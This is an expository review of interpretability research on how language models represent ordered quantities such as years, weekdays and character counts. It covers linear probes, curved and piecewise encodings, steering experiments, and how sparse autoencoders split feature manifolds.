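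Because the u's are independent, a researcher can choose w to give the products w·u₁, w·u₂ and so on any values. The probe can therefore return any weighted sum of the f's plus a constant, and nothing else. The set of weighted sums is called the span of the f's. If z is in the span, some probe recovers it exactly, however much the other terms bend the curve. For example, the points (z, z²) form a parabola, and a probe with weights (1, 0) returns z at every point on it.

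In real activations, w must also avoid the directions that encode the artist, the genre and everything else about the song. This is often possible in a space of thousands of dimensions if only a few features are present at a time and different features are encoded in nearly orthogonal directions.

Modell turned this derivation into a search method. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method instead finds the function of the year that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best, then the best one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Every function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out trivial answers. Modell proves that these functions have the same span as the f's if there is unlimited data and the year is independent of everything else in the activation. This is because the average output of any probe over songs from one year is w·φ(z)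 plus a constant, so the function of the year that the probe predicts best is always in the span of the f's.

In Llama 2 7B, the most readable function of a work's release date was very close to the year itself. But for places in the United States, one function of position was more readable than either latitude or longitude.

### Bending, dimensions and wrap-around

Often z is not quite in the span but close to it. Take angles θ spread evenly from −90 to 90 degrees and put each one at the point (cos θ, sin θ), which gives a semicircle of radius 1. The cosine is the same for θ and −θ, so it doesn't help to predict θ, and the best probe uses the sine alone. With angles in radians,

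R² = Cov(θ, sin θ)² / (Var(θ) × Var(sin θ)) = (2/π)² / (π²/12 × 1/2) ≈ 0.9855.

The probe predicts 73° × sin θ. This prediction is exact in the middle of the range, 17 degrees short at each end, and typically off by about 6 degrees. With errors this small, few researchers would suspect that the encoding is a half circle.

But the curve is far from straight. Its ends are at (0, −1) and (0, 1), and the point halfway between them is (0, 0), a full radius away from every point on the curve. The probe reads 0 degrees there, just as it does at (1, 0), the true position of 0 degrees, so its reading doesn't show whether the network would ever produce that activation. An intervention that moves in a straight line can reach activations the network would never produce, and in a small simulation described in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, this resulted in garbled images.

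Papers on this subject often use "nonlinear" for three different properties. An encoding can bend, meaning that its direction changes as the value grows. It can occupy more dimensions than the quantity has, as a bent curve representing years does. It can also wrap around, so that the largest value is next to the smallest. The table shows how these properties affect readout when values are spread evenly over the range.

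| Encoding | Dimensions occupied | Bends | Wraps around | Best linear probe for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic line, 1 to 1,000 | 1 | No | No | R² = 0.77 |
| Parabola (z, z²) | 2 | Yes | No | Exact |
| Semicircle | 2 | Yes | No | R² = 0.99 |
| Full circle | 2 | Yes | Yes | R² = 0.61 |
| Helix (z, cos z, sin z) | 3 | Yes | No | Exact |

A linear probe reads the semicircle better than the logarithmic line, even though the line is the only straight encoding here. It reads the full circle worst because no combination of a sine and a cosine of the same angle can keep rising all the way round. How well a linear probe reads an encoding therefore doesn't show whether the encoding is curved.

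### Circles for weekdays and months

The best-known curved encodings in language models come from Engels and colleagues' *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Before claiming that a model has a two-dimensional feature, they needed to exclude pairs of one-dimensional features that merely happen to be plotted together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

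- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are their rough example.
- a and b are never active together. An example is a separate marker for each breed of dog.

A feature that no rotation can split in either way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. Once the horizontal position is known, only two vertical positions are possible. The parabola and the helix are also irreducible, yet a linear probe can read z exactly along one direction in each.

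Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features. These small networks learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The researchers grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, the plot for one group showed the weekdays in order around a circle. Plots for other groups showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months.

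Real features meet the definition only to a degree, so Engels and colleagues scored each group on how much information its two coordinates share under the rotation that minimises it, and on how many of its points fall in a narrow band around a line. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. Such features may be rare, most may need more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

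They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday or which month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125. Of the 49 weekday questions, Llama got 29 right and Mistral 31. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do this arithmetic with them. It got 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, which is about what guessing would give.

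For the intervention, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the first five principal components of the activation on the starting day's token. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of both larger models, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The position on the circle is therefore nearly sufficient for the task. The experiment erased everything else, so it can't rule out that the model normally also uses other copies of the day.

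### Counting characters in a line of text

The most detailed account of how a model uses a curved encoding concerns the number of characters in a line. When text has a fixed line width, as in old emails or court rulings, a model has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens, not characters, so it must add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed most line breaks correctly at every width.

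A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, which is almost the same as the semicircle's score and just as misleading. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages, they needed six components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a single curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. The researchers had started with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress, partly because they didn't yet know to separate the current count from the line width.

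They made progress with a dictionary of ten million features, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features respond to the character count, each over its own range. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the counts grow, and at most counts two features are active at once. Adding up the ten feature vectors in proportion to their activity closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near the vectors, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation.

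Two interventions support this account. Erasing the main directions of the curve from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. In the second, the model had written 42 characters of a 50-character line and the next word needed ten, so it predicted a line break. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count c:

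a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Because the path is curved, the added vector μ_c − μ₄₂ points in different directions for different values of c, so this is not linear control.

### How rotation detects the end of the line

At each line break token, a second curve encodes the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads compare the current count with that width to determine how much room is left. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier one. The larger their dot product, the more the current token draws on the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i.

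A plain circle is enough to see why this works. Put count i at the angle iω and width k at the angle kω, and let the head rotate the counts forward by ε steps. The dot product is then

cos((i + ε − k)ω),

which is greatest when k = i + ε. With ε = 5, a count of 45 gives the maximum for a width of 50, and a count of 95 gives it for a width of 100. One fixed rotation detects "five characters left" at any width. If both quantities lay on straight lines through zero, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would then give a stronger signal for a width of 100 than for a width of 50, though there is far more room left.

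One head is not enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku has several such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. Their outputs add up to a new curve that lies mostly within two dimensions and spaces the numbers of remaining characters about evenly.

In later layers, the remaining space and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, each only slightly curved, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random token that precedes a line break above a random token that doesn't 91 per cent of the time. Several attention heads together produce the count. In the first layer, each head's contribution lies nearly along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the contributions are added.

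To test the mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues looked for inputs that would mislead it. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the model's line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

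All of this comes from one model whose weights are not public. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported a result contrary to Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. So the details may not carry over to other models.

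### What a network gains by bending

Gurnee and colleagues give two advantages of curved encodings, rotation and resolution. Resolution is how well the model can tell 41 characters from 42. If 150 counts were equally spaced on a straight line starting at zero, either the vectors for high counts would be very long or the steps between neighbours would be tiny. Long vectors wouldn't help much, because models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. Giving every count its own dimension would keep neighbours well apart, but it would take 150 dimensions and make 41 as far from 42 as from 140.

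A curve can separate neighbouring counts more widely while using few dimensions. If the 150 counts are spread over a semicircle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.021 apart. Adding a second circle on which the counts go round five times, and shrinking both so that every vector still has length 1, puts neighbours 0.15 apart, seven times as far, in four dimensions. On the second circle alone, 10 and 40 would be almost the same point, but the semicircle keeps them apart. The number helix combines slow and fast waves in the same way.

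Packing a curve into few dimensions causes what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Similarity to a given count falls with distance from it, becomes negative, and then rises again. They reproduced this by starting with 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours on a ring, and keeping the five dimensions that best preserve those similarities. The rippled curves they call optimal are the best approximation to a pattern of similarity that they chose, and nobody has shown that this pattern is the best one for predicting line breaks.

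The gain in resolution is also hard to see in the probe scores. Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the exact count out of 150 options, and its typical error was 5 characters. An R² of 0.985 corresponds to about the same error if the counts are spread evenly. Much of the error may therefore come from the model's own count, in which case no probe could remove it.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest a more general reason for bending. Each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activation, so, like a linear probe, it can read only functions in the span. A straight line makes only z readable. On the semicircle, a weighted sum can also return cos θ, which is high in the middle of the range and low at both ends, so a later neuron could respond only to values near the middle.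 Each extra dimension adds another function. Modell and colleagues use p + 2 dimensions to make all polynomials up to degree p readable while keeping vectors at a fixed length. This explains why curvature would be useful to a network, but training might also produce it for other reasons, including the statistics of the text.

### Distance along the curve

If an encoding bends, the straight-line distance between two activations understates how far apart the values are. The ends of the semicircle are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the curve. Modell and colleagues asked when distance along the curve matches distance between values. They assume that φ(z) always has length 1 and that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two encodings is some decreasing function g of the squared distance between the values. Two vectors of length 1 whose angle has cosine c are √(2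 − 2c) apart. For values a small distance δ apart, this gives

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(δ²) ≈ −2g′(0)δ².

Every small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding step in value. Adding up the steps gives their theorem that the length of any path on the curve is that same constant times its length in values, however the curve bends.

They tested this on the representations of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had extracted from GPT-2. They estimated distances along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. Ranking the years by their distance from 1900 put them almost perfectly in order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. A closed loop could not give this result, because the distance from 1900 would start to fall halfway round. The years therefore form an open curve, although they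 look circular in some two-dimensional plots.

Distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years between two dates, because recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), choosing 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. The distances then fitted a straight line with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. This agrees with the evidence Li and colleagues found in some larger models for years measured from the present. However, Modell and colleagues compared only two scales and chose the reference year instead of fitting it, so another scale that stretches recent years might fit equally well. They also warn that a single false link between distant parts of the curve can cause large errors.

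Measuring along the curve also avoids mistaking curvature for compression. Suppose a network places values at equal steps along a quarter circle, from 0 to 90 degrees, and a researcher records their positions on the axis sin θ. The first ten degrees cover 0.174 on that axis and the last ten only 0.015, so the spacing looks heavily compressed even though the steps along the curve are equal. Curvature could partly explain the shrinking steps that AlQuabeh and colleagues measured along a single component. Cacioli's results are harder to explain this way, because on an evenly spaced arc of up to half a circle, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, and the linear prediction would have ranked the distances perfectly.

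Modell and colleagues also examined a third dimension of the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B. The circles weave up and down in that dimension, much as the character-count curve does. In one of OpenAI's text embedding models, the dates of the year form a closed loop that is not a flat circle. Distances along this loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates.

### Choosing between candidate shapes

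These studies each examine one shape for one quantity. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, set several shapes against one another. Each candidate is a rule for how far apart two values should be. For a line the distance is |y₁ − y₂|, for a logarithmic line it is |log y₁ − log y₂|, and for a circle it is the straight-line distance between two points on the rim. The method finds a linear map W from the activations to three dimensions that matches these distances as closely as possible. It then measures the remaining mismatch, called stress, on activations that played no part in the fit:

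S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

Each prompt describes three people and asks a question about them, such as who was the first to take a bus, given the date each person took one. Tiblias and colleagues ran the prompts on instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Calendar dates fitted a circle best. Durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line, as did frequencies from daily to once every six years. Tiblias and colleagues note that they chose durations and frequencies that were already logarithmically spaced, so the compression may be a product of the dataset.

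The shape also depended on the question. Birth dates formed a circle when the question was about order, but when the prompt asked who was born in spring, the dates at the end of the prompt fell into separate clusters for the seasons. A researcher who finds one shape at one token therefore can't assume that the model uses it for every task.

Stress scores for different shapes were often close, and the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to establish which shape fit best for each task. The span derivation may explain why the scores were so close. Because W can be any linear map, a low stress for the circle means that the sine and cosine of the date are both nearly in the span, but the span can contain other functions too. For example, if the encoding is a helix, one choice of W extracts a perfect line and another extracts a perfect circle. Tiblias and colleagues raise the possibility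 that models keep several valid geometries at once.

When the method was also applied to world cities, distances on a sphere fitted slightly better than distances on a plane in all three models tested. Earlier probes for latitude and longitude would not have revealed this curvature, because on a sphere a weighted sum returns the sine of the latitude, which is nearly proportional to latitude except towards the poles.

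To test whether models use these structures, the researchers added random noise to the fitted dimensions of the temporal expression's activation in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy fell even when the noise affected only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This locates the information in a small subspace, but it isn't evidence for a particular shape, because noise would reduce accuracy just as much whether the dates lay on a circle, a line or a set of clusters.

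### What "linear" means

Whether curved encodings refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes at least three things that researchers have studied under that name. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses "linear" to mean that a concept is a direction and its intensity is the distance along it, but concedes that other principled definitions allow curves.

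Several of the quantities above are not encoded along a single direction. Weekdays lie on a loop, and the character count occupies six dimensions even though it is one number. In both cases, interventions indicate that the model uses the extra dimensions. The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker because it covers only how the model stores years.

Engels and colleagues meant their title to reject only this version of the hypothesis. In a footnote added after their first draft set off a debate, they agree that their circles are linear in another sense, because each lies within a low-dimensional flat subspace. They keep the second half of the hypothesis, that an activation is a sum of nearly orthogonal parts, but they allow each part to have several dimensions.

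In his 2024 note on the same debate, Chris Olah of Anthropic writes that the company's 2022 definition conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. He thinks only the second matters much. It requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's vector scale with its intensity. A curve can meet both requirements, because each point on it defines a ray from the origin, along which the strength changes but the meaning doesn't. Olah argues that successful probes and steering vectors were always evidence for mathematical linearity, and that interpretability research could adapt easily to curves but would be "back to the drawing board" without linearity. He isn't confident his definitions will last.

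Two results from Engels and colleagues bear on Olah's picture. In GPT-2, the first principal component of the calendar features was a strength direction that changed the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone, as it would be for a bundle of rays. In Mistral, they moved the weekday activation to a grid of points at different angles and distances from the centre, and concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day. Olah also suggested testing whether a feature is truly continuous by checking whether midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay further towards Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

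Modell uses "linear" in another sense, to describe information that a linear projection can recover, and says that curved encodings are compatible with the hypothesis. This is true of every curve, because the span derivation implies that each one makes some functions of the quantity linearly readable. The claim is therefore weak, since it holds even for a quantity encoded on a full circle, whose value no linear probe can read accurately.

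The additive version, φ(z) + η(ξ), makes the stronger prediction that the curve for songs should have the same shape and size as the curve for books, because the year contributes the same vector whatever the artist or genre. Few of these studies test this directly, but one finding is weak evidence against it. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all respond to counts of about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another mainly in long lines, and the third mainly when the line is nearly full. If the activations themselves differ in this way, the count's contribution depends on the width. But a dictionary may also split one feature into several for reasons unrelated to the geometry. Comparing the count curves in short and long lines would help distinguish these explanations.

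## Piecewise encodings: decades, states and detectors for ranges

A network can also use a piecewise encoding, in which different local features represent different parts of a quantity's range. One feature might be active only for songs from around 1960 and another only for songs from around 1970. A single axis would instead represent every year with the same vector, scaled by a different amount. The ten range-tuned features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the piecewise description, as does the mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured for places.

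### Seven detectors and one probe

Suppose a network has seven detectors for release years, centred on 1950, 1960 and so on to 2010. Each centre c has its own vector u_c of length 1, at right angles to the others, and the detector's activity in year z is

t_c(z) = max(0, 1 − |z − c|/10).

This function is 1 at the centre year and falls linearly to 0 ten years to either side, so its graph looks like a tent. For the year 1965, the detectors for 1960 and 1970 are both at 0.5 and the others are at 0. The activation is the sum of the seven vectors, each multiplied by its detector's activity.

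A probe that weights each detector by its centre reads every year from 1950 to 2010 exactly. For 1965 it returns 0.5 × 1960 + 0.5 × 1970 = 1965. Its R² is 1, as it would be for evenly spaced points on a straight line.

One way to try to change the year is to add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activation. Subtracting 1980 from each centre first gives the weights −30, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30. These sum to zero, so adding any multiple of them keeps the total activity at 1, as it is for every real year. Adding α times these weights raises the probe's reading by α times the sum of their squares, or 2,800α, so a shift of ten years needs α = 1/280 and one of forty years needs α = 1/70.

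| State | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | Probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 1965 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1965 |
| 1965 shifted by 10 years | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1975 |
| Real 1975 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1975 |
| 1965 shifted by 40 years | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2005 |
| Real 2005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2005 |

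The probe outputs the intended year after both edits, but neither produces an activation that matches any real year. After the ten-year shift, the activation still looks mostly like 1965, and the 1980 detector is unchanged. After the forty-year shift, the late detectors are active, the 1960 and 1970 detectors are still partly on, and the 1950 detector is negative, which never happens for a real year.

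Choosing a different vector wouldn't solve the problem. Going from 1965 to 1975 lowers the 1960 detector by 0.5 and raises the 1980 detector by 0.5. Going from 1975 to 1985 lowers the 1970 detector by 0.5 and raises the 1990 detector by 0.5. These two changes are at right angles, so no single vector can make both. Linear control does work exactly within one decade. The activation moves in a straight line from 1960 to 1970, where its path turns by 120 degrees, so adding multiples of u₁₉₇₀ − u₁₉₆₀ can set any year between those two.

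### Finding the readable functions

An ordinary probe for the year can't detect such pieces, but Modell's search for the most readable functions of the year might. The method, called the Manifold Probe, looks for a function f and a set of weights w that make

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the activation for work i and zᵢ its release date. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply, so the method can't simply follow chance patterns in the data. The earlier conditions on f, including a variance of 1, still apply.

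One way to solve this is to alternate between two regressions. Start with some function of the year and fit a ridge regression that predicts it from the activations. Then fit a smooth curve to those predictions, plotted against the year, and rescale it to a variance of 1. That curve becomes the new target, and the procedure repeats until nothing changes. Modell proves that it reaches the best solution under mild conditions. A last regression finds the vector that goes with each function f_k,

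u_k = (1/n) Σ f_k(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄),

where x̄ is the average activation. Adding up the vectors u_k, each multiplied by f_k(z), gives the estimated curve φ̂(z).

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 of the songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, half of them for fitting and half for testing. In both datasets, the functions' readability rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. For places, three functions were much more readable than the rest at every layer.

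The individual functions are partly arbitrary, because rotating them and their vectors together leaves the curve unchanged. Modell therefore used Varimax, a standard method for finding the rotation that makes the functions as sparse as possible, with a few large values and many near zero. At layer 16, rotating the first five time functions produced five that together roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Many of the 32 rotated place functions were concentrated on particular US states.

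This doesn't yet show that the network has decade features. Varimax looks for local pieces, and it can find them in an encoding that has none. Take a quantity that runs round a loop, such as the time of year, and encode it with a constant and the sines and cosines of θ, 2θ and 3θ. None of these seven functions singles out any date. If they are suitably scaled, though, one rotation turns them into seven shifted copies of

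D(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ + 2 cos 3θ)/7,

which is 1 at its own centre and 0 at the centres of the other six, with only small ripples in between. The result looks like a set of detectors for seven parts of the year. Another rotation would put all seven centres three weeks later and be just as good.

Linear separation is not strong evidence of decade features either, because a curve alone can produce it. A straight cut can separate any stretch of a semicircle from the rest, so it could separate the 1960s, but also 1955 to 1964. Modell doesn't compare calendar decades with ten-year periods that start mid-decade, which would be a more useful test. The five functions also can't include an independent marker for each of seven decades, because that would take six functions in addition to a constant.

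The rotated time functions have R² scores of 0.34 to 0.44 on unseen works, compared with about 0.79 for the year itself in Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the same model. Rotation can't improve accuracy overall, because it leaves the total squared error of the five predictions unchanged.

The state features are somewhat harder to explain as a product of the rotation, because states have irregular shapes. But 32 local functions spread over the 48 mainland states would each cover an area not much bigger than a state. Features that stop at state borders would be evidence of real state labels, but Modell doesn't measure how closely the features follow the borders.

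### Steering with the fitted curve

To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell fitted a three-dimensional version of it at each layer and used its points as steering vectors. The test covered 1,400 unseen works, 200 from each decade, with prompts that asked for the release date. At the last token of the title, Modell replaced the activation x with

x + 100 φ̂(z)

for each layer in turn and each target year z from 1950 to 2020. That makes 2,240 interventions per prompt. The measure of success was the probability that the model would answer with a year within two years of the target.

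The interventions worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade in which the work came out. The best layer and the size of the effect also depended heavily on the target decade. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Modell plotted the average probability of each answer against the target year and found diagonal streaks, which means the answers tended to follow the target. Still, Modell claims only "some success". The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a valid year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

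This is good evidence that the model uses something in these directions. Steering has no effect after layer 20, even though the year is still about as readable there, so being able to read the year at a layer doesn't show that the model uses it at that layer. The model has probably already passed the year to later tokens by then, as Zhu and colleagues found for numbers in addition problems.

Modell compared the steered runs only with unsteered ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a curved path works better than a straight one. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes a test with multiples of a single vector. The experiment also doesn't test the decade features, because a curve in three dimensions has too few dimensions to represent them.

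The steered activations are also unlikely to lie on the curve, even though the added vectors trace it. The formula for u_k already puts φ̂(z) on the scale of the activations, so a multiplier of 1 would add roughly what the year contributes to an ordinary song's activation. Modell used a multiplier of 100 and did not remove the song's original year. Because the network rescales activations before each layer reads them, adding a vector that large may obscure most of the information the token had carried. The steering's success is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would respond properly to a small move along the curve.

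### Brackets, indentation and tables

Local features like those for character counts don't appear for every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar searched Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B for local features representing bracket depth (how many brackets are open), the indentation of Python code, row and column positions in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers.

For the two Gemma models, they used published sparse autoencoders. For each task, they took the twenty features whose average activity differed most between values. They called a feature selective if its peak activity was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its activity roughly rose or fell across the whole range. The feature counts below are for the layer with the most selective features, and the probe scores cover all three models.

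| Quantity | Range | Probe score on unseen tokens | Selective, 2B / 9B | Monotonic, 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 15 / 9 | 4 / 5 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 8 / 10 | 2 / 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | Over 98% correct | Not given | Not given |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | R² 0.54–0.69 | 12 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

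Bassi and Tomar's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that features tile bracket depth and table columns cleanly in all the models, meaning that each feature covers its own part of the range. They give no feature counts for columns, and nobody had published a sparse autoencoder for Qwen3 4B.

Even for bracket depth, the activations may encode little of the order. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 is clearly different. A single feature for "no open brackets" would produce much the same pattern, including a first principal component that captures over 90 per cent of the variance. The probes were at least 99 per cent accurate on their training tokens but 53 to 57 per cent accurate on unseen ones, which indicates heavy overfitting, although guessing would get only 9 per cent.

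Bassi and Tomar say the result is clean because a model can compute depth from the token itself, but the same bracket can occur at any depth. They find the arrangement already in the embedding layer, before the model has used any context, so the arrangement there can reflect only which characters tend to occur at which depths.

For indentation and table rows, the features mostly detected the value 0 and did not divide up the rest of the range. Four features in Gemma 2 2B were in the top twenty for several tasks, and all four mainly detected zero. Bassi and Tomar describe them as marking the beginning of a structure.

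The order-of-magnitude task had many selective features, but their activity rose and fell erratically from one value to the next. This is better evidence against ordered tiling than the lack of monotonic features, because good tiling needs few monotonic features. Of the seven tent-shaped detectors, only the two at the ends of the range, for 1950 and 2010, are monotonic. The numbers of selective features are also hard to compare between tasks, because a feature must peak at more than three times its mean to count as selective, and the tasks have different numbers of values. A feature equally active at two of the six indentation levels and inactive at the rest peaks at exactly three times its mean and fails, while one equally active at only four of the fifteen rows passes.

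The arrangement also varied between models with similar probe scores. In Qwen3 4B, attention heads changed the relative distances between indentation levels far more than in either Gemma model, and the heads with the strongest effect kept the levels in order. Similar heads for order of magnitude did not keep the magnitudes in order.

In a final test, Bassi and Tomar replaced an activation's components along the three main directions of the averages with those from a token with a different value. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the indentation probe's accuracy from 93 per cent to 43 per cent, while swapping the components along three random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that the information is concentrated in a few dimensions. As they acknowledge, the test measures the probe's output, not the model's, so it doesn't show that the model uses those dimensions.

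### A probe for every value

Researchers can also build the pieces into the probe. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduces linear field probing, which assigns a point in activation space to every value of a quantity instead of finding one weight vector for all of them. According to Modell, this means dividing the range into steps and fitting a linear classifier for each. The classifiers' weight vectors then trace a shape. Yocum and colleagues prove that this shape determines which functions of the quantity can be read out linearly, much as the span did for curved encodings.

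*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies the method to a model's estimate of an average. The model reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, and a set of probes at each layer classifies the mean as 300, 350 and so on up to 700. The researchers report that the means are separable and that the probes' weight vectors change smoothly from one value to the next, so vectors for intermediate means can be interpolated. They conclude that the probes form a coherent field rather than a collection of unrelated classifiers.

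The paper describes these probes as a piecewise-linear tiling of the manifold, but the pieces can come entirely from the classifiers. Suppose the model stored the mean μ on a perfectly straight line, as μ times a vector v of length 1. Give the classifier for each candidate value m the weights mv and the constant −m²/2, so that its score is

mμ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (μ − m)²/2.

The score is highest for the candidate nearest to μ. With a true mean of 470, the classifier for 450 scores 110,250, the one for 500 scores 110,000, and all the others score less. Nine classifiers therefore divide the line into nine ranges, although nothing in the activations changes at the boundaries.

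The weight vectors are more informative than the classifiers' accuracy. On this line, the vectors all point in the same direction and differ only in length. With the tent-shaped detectors, the classifiers for 1960 and 2000 would need weights in different directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a curve

The training objective of sparse autoencoders rewards splitting a quantity into pieces, so the pieces they find may reflect the objective rather than the network, even though the autoencoders don't receive the quantity's values. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a plain circle. The training loss was the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the features' total activity.

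Simple trigonometry shows why more features help. Place n feature vectors of length 1 evenly around a circle of radius 1. A point that coincides with one of them needs a total activity of 1. A point halfway between two neighbours needs both, and to reconstruct it exactly their total activity must be

1/cos(π/n).

This penalty is 1.41 with four features, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with twenty-four. Four features can rebuild the circle perfectly, but adding more keeps reducing the penalty by smaller and smaller amounts. Michaud and colleagues found that their autoencoders did divide the circle into ever smaller arcs as the dictionary grew. The circle has no natural divisions, so the number of arcs depended on the size of the dictionary.

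An autoencoder could waste most of its dictionary on one very common curve. If dividing the curve more finely keeps reducing the loss, even slowly, adding features there may help more than learning rare concepts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million distinct concepts. They don't know whether this happens in practice. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape, and the loss soon levelled off. Real encodings may vary in this way too, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius varies in GPT-2's calendar circles.

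*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features is active for every value, and together they act as coordinates for the curve. In shattering, each part of the curve has its own features, with almost no overlap. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping features and no small group that accounts for the whole curve. The tents are close to shattering, while the sine and cosine of a circle resemble compact capture, except that a sparse autoencoder's features can't be negative.

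To find out what decides the outcome, Bhalla and colleagues generated artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, helices and line segments, and varied how many features the autoencoder could use at once. With about four features, it captured the shapes compactly. With fewer, it broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, it diluted them. The shapes were the same throughout, so whether they came out in pieces depended on a setting the researcher chose.

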